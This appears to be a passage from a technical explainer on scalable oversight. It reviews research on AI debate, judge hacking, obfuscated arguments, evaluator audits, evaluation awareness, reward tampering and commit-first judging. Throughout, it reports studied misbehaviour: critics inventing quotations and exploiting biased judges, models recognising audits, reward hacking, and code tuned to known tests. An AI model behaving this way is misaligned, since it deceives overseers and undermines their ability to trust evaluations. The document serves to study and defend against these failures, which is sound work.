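A critic is rewarded based on the judge's verdict, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. The researchers kept the contest balanced by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs and reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. They think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

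A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge that would have understood a longer explanation. A word limit also leaves the critic ways to sway the judge other than length. At 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the contest, though the generator's accuracy held up.

Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. In most runs, the prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward was the share of votes the generator lost. It learned to point out steps the generator had really skipped, which was useful. It also learned to complain about the problem's wording, for example that it didn't specify whether numbers were real or complex.

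The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the generator could reply to the critique, the judge went back to looking at the mathematics, and the generator became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. A reply therefore seems most useful when the judge can't detect false claims by itself, which may be why removing replies did no harm in the experiments with finished models.

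Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. There too, training with a critic made the generator more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions at the start, which Kenton and colleagues believe is why the other researchers had to handicap it by shortening its reasoning.

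A generator can improve even as its judge becomes less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. Without a critic, the judge accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions and 50 percent of the wrong ones, so 82 of its 100 verdicts are right. A harsh critic lowers these rates to 50 and 5 percent. Only 59 verdicts are now right, mostly because the judge rejects 40 correct solutions. But the gap between the two rates has grown from 40 to 45 points, so the generator has slightly more to gain from being correct.

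Developers who use the judge only for training might accept this, but the billing company acts on each verdict, so half of its good repairs would never go live.

Even a critic with the right incentives may fail to persuade the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model for classifying the solutions itself, it learned reasonably well. The model could identify correct solutions but had trouble persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

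### People as judges

The judges in the hidden-story debates had no prior opinions about the stories, but people who oversee real decisions often have opinions about the question beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges from two groups whose beliefs about it differed. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after they read a debate, and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent after a consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

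Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Some judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Others questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

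The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not far above a coin flip. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Carro and colleagues then asked other participants about a related statement the debate hadn't covered, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this could also be chance.

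Among the language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall might be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so this isn't an even comparison with people. But Carro and colleagues also gave model judges false initial beliefs, and in most settings debate still didn't help them as much as it helped people.

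Several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of models. When panels of similar judges discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone was right gave up the correct answer more often than a judge who alone was wrong adopted it. This pattern reversed in panels of diverse judges.

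None of these debaters had trained to win over human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked at what such debaters might learn to do. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote only one side's speeches to use a rhetorical technique. The techniques were putting a point early so that it frames the rest, using professional-sounding jargon, including a logical fallacy, and writing longer speeches. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

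The techniques moved verdicts toward whichever side used them by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. This figure includes shifts toward both the culprit and the innocent suspect. If people named the real culprit 60 percent of the time in a plain debate, a shift of this size against the honest side would lower that to about 51 percent.

The underlying story was the same in every version, and the instructions forbade debaters to make up facts. But the longer speeches added one supporting reason, so their effect may not come from length alone. The study was too small to show that any single technique works, although the estimated effects of all four were in the same direction.

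Liu and colleagues also filtered the rewritten debates through six language models before anyone saw them, keeping a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and unselected rhetoric might have a smaller effect. Rewarding a debater in training would apply the same kind of selection over many more attempts. As with Perez and colleagues' evidence agents, feedback from models was enough to find material that sways people.

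Only one side used the techniques in each debate. If both sides learned them, the effects might cancel out, or the debate might become harder for everyone to follow. Nobody has tested this with people.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting any weakness in the judge, by making an argument in which nobody can find the mistake.

The prime-counting game of the previous section assumed an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain that a dishonest debater facing a more limited opponent can break an easy question into subclaims that are very hard to check. Both debaters may know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in earlier experiments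 with debates of this kind.

Suppose the billing company's coding agent defends a faulty repair with 100 claims about how the parts of the program work together, 99 of them true. Its opponent has good reason to think the repair is wrong but can't tell which claim is false, and the rules let it challenge only one. If it picks at random, it will challenge a true claim 99 times out of 100, and the judge will see the coding agent defend that claim successfully. If the judge responds by distrusting every long argument, an honest agent with 100 true claims will lose too.

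Prover-estimator debate changes what the opponent has to do. It works as follows:

1. The prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer.

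The estimator can win without finding the flaw, because if neither side can locate a mistake, the prover can't point to a probability that is clearly wrong. In the billing example, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 percent, which is right on average because one of them is false. The prover might show that a particular claim is certain, but this would correct the estimate by only one percentage point. Yet if the claims were independent and the argument needed all of them, it would hold only 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), which is too weak to support the repair.

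The protocol would also reject an honest prover whose 100 claims were all true, because the estimates would be the same. An honest prover needs an argument that holds up despite small doubts about its parts, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. For example, if the repair is sound whenever at least 90 of 100 overlapping checks hold, then 99 percent confidence in each independent check makes the conclusion practically certain. In their code review example, the programmer provides enough tests that no single one is decisive.

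Under these rules, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins against any estimator if it has a stable argument made of subclaims it can solve. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated and unstable. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's. When stability fails, the protocol errs towards safety, because it rejects some true answers but doesn't accept false ones.

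The results also assume that the question has a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no, that people answer the simplest questions correctly, and that training brings both sides close to their best strategies. The experiments on rhetoric give some reason to doubt the second assumption. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong. No one knows how many real questions have stable arguments, and a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before may have none.

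### What to check before using a debate

The billing company should first find out who has the information. If the judge can't see the test log, an opponent who can quote from it may help a great deal. But a fixed view that includes the complete test output would help in much the same way with less effort, and wouldn't depend on how well anybody argues. To find the errors that a debate might fix, the engineers can run the judge on old code changes with all the important evidence in view and see what it still gets wrong.

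The engineers can then test the critic on the same past changes, without the judge. If the critic recognizes faulty changes no better than the judge does, the results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggest that adding it won't help. The engineers should count approvals of faulty changes separately from rejections of good ones, since a harsh critic can reduce the first while increasing the second.

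The engineers can plant false objections to test whether the judge verifies what it reads. For example, they could take a good repair and add a critique claiming that a test failed, when the log given to the judge shows that it passed. A judge that checks the log will dismiss the critique rather than reject the repair. The engineers can also add a correct objection, worded briefly and flatly, to a faulty repair and see whether the judge takes it as seriously as a forceful one.

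Finally, they need to know whether the rules favour one side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions. When debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. Models that could choose a side also tended to pick the one a description of the judge suggested it would like, even when they had earlier given the opposite view. Having both sides write at the same time and judging each debate in both orders reduces the effect of speaking order, and telling debaters nothing about the judge should reduce their tendency to choose the side it would like.

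If the company trains its agents with the debate, it has to repeat these checks throughout training, using cases with known answers held out of the training data. Early in training, the critic in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues often admitted that a solution was correct, so a single test at that stage would have made it look fair.

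## Auditing the evaluator's inputs and choosing safeguards

To find out whether a selector is misleading the evaluator now, engineers have to audit a sample of the cases it is handling. Tests on old cases can show only that it did no harm when the engineers tried it.

### An audit in five steps

1. Log the full record of every case, including the views that the selector compared and rejected, in storage that neither the policy nor the selector can edit.
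2. Draw cases at random after the selector has chosen their views.
3. Get three verdicts on each case from the same evaluator, using the selector's view, a random view of equal size and the full record.
4. Compare each verdict with the ground truth, or with a costlier review by someone who hasn't seen the verdicts.
5. Repeat with new cases after every round of training.

An evaluator that reads 20 of 400 events will make some mistakes because it has read so little. It makes those mistakes on the random view too, so any extra mistakes on the selector's view come from the selection. The verdict on the full record shows what the evaluator gets wrong even when it sees every event.

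An audit can go out of date quickly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on school mathematics, using each model's approval of its own answers as the reward. Zhou also checked the answers against a key that was kept out of the prompts and the reward. Accuracy stayed at about 20 percent while the approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent. A frozen copy of the judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers early in training and 89 percent later. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning. With reasoning allowed, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points.

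### Reading a nine-point gap

Suppose an audit turns up 500 wrong answers. The evaluator approves 90 of them (18 percent) on the selector's view and 45 (9 percent) on a random view, a gap of 9 percentage points. How precise that figure is depends on how far the two groups overlap. If 30 answers are in both, the evaluator approved 60 only on the selector's view and 15 only on the random view. Using the formula for paired verdicts in *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*,

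variance = [(60 + 15)/500 − 0.09²] / 500 = 0.000284.

The standard error is the square root of this, 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 to 12.3 points. If the engineers had kept only the totals of 90 and 45, they would not know the overlap, which could be anything from complete (an interval of 6.5 to 11.5 points) to none (4.5 to 13.5 points).

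McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired verdicts, compares the 60 with the 15. If the choice of view made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million audits. With fewer disagreements, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the common "exact" version is too cautious and that the mid-*p* version works better. For example, *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) compared two ways of picking an answer on 300 questions. One was right on seven questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened once. The exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.070 and mid-*p* gives 0.039. Only the second is below the usual 0.05 threshold, so engineers should choose the version before they see the data.

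The selector's view doubles the rate of wrong approvals compared with a random view, a gap of 9 points. Testing the evaluator on the full record helps explain why. If it then approves only 40 of the 500 wrong answers, the selector is leaving out something that matters. If it approves 88, the selector's view has mostly reproduced the evaluator's own mistakes, and the random view may just have contained too little evidence for the evaluator to approve many answers.

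Even a selector that causes such a gap may be worth keeping. Suppose the audit also covers 500 correct answers, and the evaluator approves 450 of them on the selector's view but only 300 on a random view. The selector then adds 150 correct approvals as well as the 45 extra wrong ones. Whether to keep it depends on how much harm a wrong approval does compared with a wrong rejection.

If only 5 percent of answers are wrong, reviewers must check about 10,000 cases to find 500 wrong ones, which is too many when each review takes a lot of work. But they can count the extra wrong approvals by checking only the cases where the two views led to different verdicts, because the other cases add equally to both counts. If the verdicts differ in 800 of the 10,000 cases, 800 reviews are enough. To estimate the error rates themselves, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the rest.

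Repeated audits raise the chance of a false alarm, to 19 percent for four independent tests at the 5 percent level. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in 12 rounds while an auditor checks some of them. A stricter threshold kept the overall false alarm rate at or below 6.5 percent but delayed detection of one fluctuating overstatement by about 1.5 rounds. Sample size mattered more. The auditor detected a steady five-point overstatement when the company reported on 1,000 people but never when it reported on 100, because the margin of error grew from 3.1 to 9.8 points. Engineers should therefore fix the sample size in advance rather than leave it to whoever runs the selector.

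### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose an audit of 300 random cases finds no wrong approvals. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 0.99 percent. The engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases.

The 1 percent is a share of all cases. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, the 300 cases contain only about 15 wrong answers. If the evaluator rejects all 15, that shows only that it approves fewer than about 18 percent of wrong answers.

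The rule also assumes that the selector treats audited cases like any others. If it recognizes 90 percent of them and behaves well on those, the engineers see only a tenth of its failures, and the limit of 1 percent becomes 10 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the engineers learn nothing about the other cases from 300 clean ones. In a simulation by Burnat and Davidson, a company that knew the audit schedule reported truthfully in the audited rounds and overstated its figure by five points in the others, and the audits never caught it. When the auditor drew the schedule at random and kept it private, the audits caught the company in all 30 runs, whether it overstated every time or tried to guess the schedule. Both strategies were simple scripts, so a company with a more sophisticated strategy might avoid detection for longer.

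Language models can often recognize a test without knowing when tests are scheduled. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between evaluation and real-use prompts in all six models it examined. Neither result shows that a model would behave differently in an audit, but Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering this internal signal changed safety-relevant behaviour.

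Selection can fit a system to its tests even if no component tries to recognize them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models revise programs for graphics chips, keeping each revision that ran faster on a known set of configurations. Of 53 programs that became faster there, 16 did not show the improvement on a hidden configuration. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware, but in nine the model had tuned the program to the known configurations. The instructions for three tasks mistakenly disclosed the hidden configuration, and some models wrote special code for it and passed the hidden test. That code disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the tasks.

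Engineers can avoid most of these problems by drawing audited cases from the ordinary log after the views are final, because the selector then has nothing to recognize, as it might with planted test cases. They also have to keep the audit results out of training, which means not using them to pick the best version of the selector. Gallego's analysis shows that a score's inflation can grow with the square root of the number of comparisons made on the same cases, so four times as many comparisons can double it.

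### Training the selector on a different signal

If a selector has learned to win approvals, the most direct remedy is to reward it for something else. The billing company could ask reviewers to mark the important events in a sample of complete logs, then reward the retriever for including those events, regardless of the judge's verdict. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) generalizes this idea. Designers map the causal routes by which an action can affect the goal, then reward only the effect along permitted routes, which for the retriever would exclude the route through the judge's verdict.

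This suits cases where reviewers can say what a good view contains. They must spend time labeling examples, and the general method also needs a causal model good enough to simulate. If the reviewers overlook some kind of event, the retriever will learn to leave it out. In an audit, the evaluator would then make errors on the retriever's view that it avoids with the full record. The new reward removes only the incentive to mislead the evaluator, so the retriever could still do so by accident.

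### Decoupled approval

Sometimes the evaluator's feedback is the only signal available, and the system's output can change how the evaluator gives it. A personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings might make the user easier to please. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action that affects the feedback from the action that the feedback rewards.

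At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1, and a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and honesty earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, if the agent carries out each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score for every query. Queries about the honest action then average 6, and queries about tampering average 5. The honest action still scores one point higher, so training favours it.

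In general, if *k* is the query, δ(*k*) the score it deserves and *c* the amount that the other action adds, the expected update is

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] · E[∇log π(*k*)].

The term ∇log π(*k*) is the change to the policy that makes *k* more likely. Its average is always zero, so tampering does not change the expected update.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback given to the agent, and the agent can push the blocks. The table shows the main results, using the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods.

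| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that counts only the approval of its current action has no reason to set up a chance to tamper later. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in a way the detector missed.

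The proof requires tampering to raise every score by the same amount, but a misleading summary raises only the score of the case it describes. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own scores "self-aggrandizing" and say that such actions violate the assumption. If the judge scores a queried summary by reading it, a misleading summary will still outscore an accurate one. Decoupling therefore suits the billing company's summarizer less well than it suits feeds and chatbots, whose output may change how users rate everything. The company would need a supervisor who can compare the queried summary with the full log.

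A supervisor may find it hard to judge an action the agent never took, since that means imagining what would have followed. The experiments also used a simulated supervisor and about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. If decoupling fails in a feed, users' ratings may rise even for randomly placed items, while independent measures of quality stay flat.

A later method in this line, *MONA* (2025), also trains the agent to look only one step ahead, and relies on the overseer to approve steps that will be useful later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed that reward hacking fell from 91.5 percent under ordinary training to zero with a perfect overseer. With the best learned overseer, the agent still didn't hack the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, versus 99.9 percent with the perfect one. An audit that measured only reward hacking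 would have missed this difference. These were short pilot runs, so longer training might help.

### Limiting how hard the selector searches

The billing company can reduce the damage from its summarizer by having it write fewer drafts. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that the chosen summary omits the failed test is 57 percent with eight drafts, 34 percent with four, and 19 percent with two. A quantilizer also limits the search, by picking at random from the better drafts.

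A weaker search also finds fewer real improvements, so this safeguard loses the most when the evaluator's scores are reliable. Zhou tested a case where it would have lost almost nothing. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. Picking the program it rated highest instead of one at random raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between the model's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

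Engineers can detect when a search has gone too far by repeating the audit with different numbers of candidates. It is a warning sign if approval keeps rising as candidates are added while accuracy stays flat. However, limiting the candidates in each case doesn't limit how much the selector learns in training, because a selector that compares only two views at a time can still learn from a million comparisons.

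### Fixing the view or drawing it at random

If every record has the same structure, engineers can decide in advance what the evaluator will see. This takes little effort and leaves nothing for a selector to choose. But the policy can learn what the view contains and let faults build up in the rest of the record. Signs of this failure are complaints about problems that the fixed view couldn't have revealed and a growing difference between verdicts based on the fixed view and those based on the full record.

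A random view works best when the evidence is spread widely. If ten of 400 events reveal a fault, a random sample of 20 events has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one event reveals it, the chance is 5 percent. When random views miss too much, the evaluator does far better with the full record. Adding a few random events to a fixed view keeps the most important material and makes it harder for the policy to predict where a fault will go unseen.

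In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse a related choice for benchmarks. In their model, a developer trains an AI system to score well with an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on any others. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. How well this works depends on how closely the developer's expectations match what people need.

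Private tests become less useful as the developer sees more of them. In the model, the limit on the resulting harm grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *F* is the number that exist. With 400 tasks and ten draws per round, this fraction reaches 20 percent after ten rounds and 50 percent after 40. With one draw per round, it is only 9 percent after 40 rounds, but each score is very noisy because it depends on a single task.

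Truong and colleagues recommend adding tasks wherever users report failures that the tests didn't predict. They simulated this with skills estimated from the results of 48 AI systems on a large set of exam questions. The harm kept growing without new tasks, but rose and then declined when they were added. The simulated developer followed the assumptions of the theory, so the result doesn't show how real companies would respond.

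The same reasoning suggests that the billing company could prepare several fixed views and pick one at random for each change after the coding agent has finished. The agent would then have to do well on all of them. Nobody has tested this with views.

### Letting the evaluator ask for more or abstain

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that gives its verdict immediately if it is confident. Otherwise, it searches the web for more evidence and tries again. If it is still unsure, it abstains and passes the case to a person.

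Letting the evaluator request more evidence suits evaluators that can detect when they lack it, which a naive evaluator often can't. In the 20-report example, three selected reports led the naive evaluator to assign 93 percent probability to the false answer, so with a 90 percent confidence threshold it would never request a fourth. Engineers can address this by fetching extra material in some randomly chosen cases, however confident the evaluator is. The material should come from storage that the selector doesn't control. Each request takes time, and a web search gives outsiders another chance to plant misleading material. If requests aren't working, wrong verdicts will cluster among the cases where the evaluator made no request.

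When a judge abstains, people have to decide the case. If the billing company's judge abstained on 15 percent of 10,000 changes and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours. An unexplained rise in abstentions on one topic may mean an outsider is blocking verdicts. If abstentions rise but the remaining verdicts are no more accurate, the judge is abstaining on the wrong cases.

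Engineers can also limit what a confident judge may decide. Zhang and colleagues allowed a judge to overrule the most common of several candidate answers only if its preferred answer appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the common one didn't. On 300 questions, a rule that included this limit was right 17.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for the judge alone. The difference is only five questions, and part of it may come from an extra answer that the rule could use. The limit wouldn't stop a selector from retrieving a document that contains the wrong answer.

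### Making the judge answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge writes down its own answer before it may use the candidate's, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer with the candidate in view still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers, compared with 1.2 percent when it had to write its own answer first. A judge that works independently can't accept wrong answers more often than it makes mistakes itself on those questions.

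*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested what happens when the judge does make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in 12 batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs in each batch became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. The table shows two runs for each method.

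| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging | Judge's own recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | Right |
| Read written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | Wrong |

In the first task, the winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, although they don't touch. The ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Commit-first judging removed the problem. In the second task, the judge's own program accepted malformed durations and passed two thirds of the hidden tests. In one run, the selected programs also ended up passing exactly two thirds, although their score was 0.99.

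Gozel suggests a quick check before using the method, which is to have the judge solve some tasks and test its answers. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts and the duration task never. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task every time. When it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs in the run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. So a more capable model isn't always the better judge for a given task. But the check doesn't fit the results as well as Gozel suggests. A judge that solves the interval task one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong answer on it, so luck may have helped.

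These results come from only two small tasks, because the generator solved the other two too easily for any gap to appear. Zhou saw the same pattern in programming, where committing to a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly hurt a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. None of the 24 relevant default judge templates that Gozel examined in eight software frameworks had the judge commit first. Nine had it work through the problem with the candidate in view, which Zhou had found ineffective.

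Both researchers studied judges that the candidate itself misled. If a selector chooses the evidence, the judge must also commit to an answer before reading that evidence, because a naive evaluator that first reads three reports for B will write down B as its own answer. Many reviews also have no single right answer to match. Zhou suggests judges could instead commit to a list of criteria or to tests a computer can run, but leaves this to future work. Before reading the summary, the billing company's judge could name the tests that must pass.

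The method adds at least one model call and suits only tasks the judge can do. When it fails, the audit shows approvals still rising while accuracy stalls, perhaps close to the judge's own accuracy.

### Matching safeguards to the pressure

Which safeguard to use depends mainly on the source of the pressure on what the evaluator sees. Engineers may need several safeguards, because one pipeline can contain all four sources.

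| Source of pressure | Where to start | What to add | Unlikely to help on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance labels from approved runs | Labels from reviewers who see the full record | A few random events in every view | Fewer candidate views, since the bias is in the labels |
| Training or selection on the verdict | A reward that bypasses the verdict, and fewer candidates | A fixed view, agreement across views or an opposing selector; commit-first judging if the judge can do the task | Abstention, since a selected view can make the evaluator confident |
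| Outsiders who write documents | Retrieval defenses and evidence that outsiders can't edit | Requests to an independent source, and human review of abstentions | A new reward for the retriever, since outsiders can adapt their text to it |
| Past clicks or verdicts that shape later views | Random placement with exposure correction | Decoupled approval, if the output changes how people rate | More data from the same loop, since it still omits what nobody saw |
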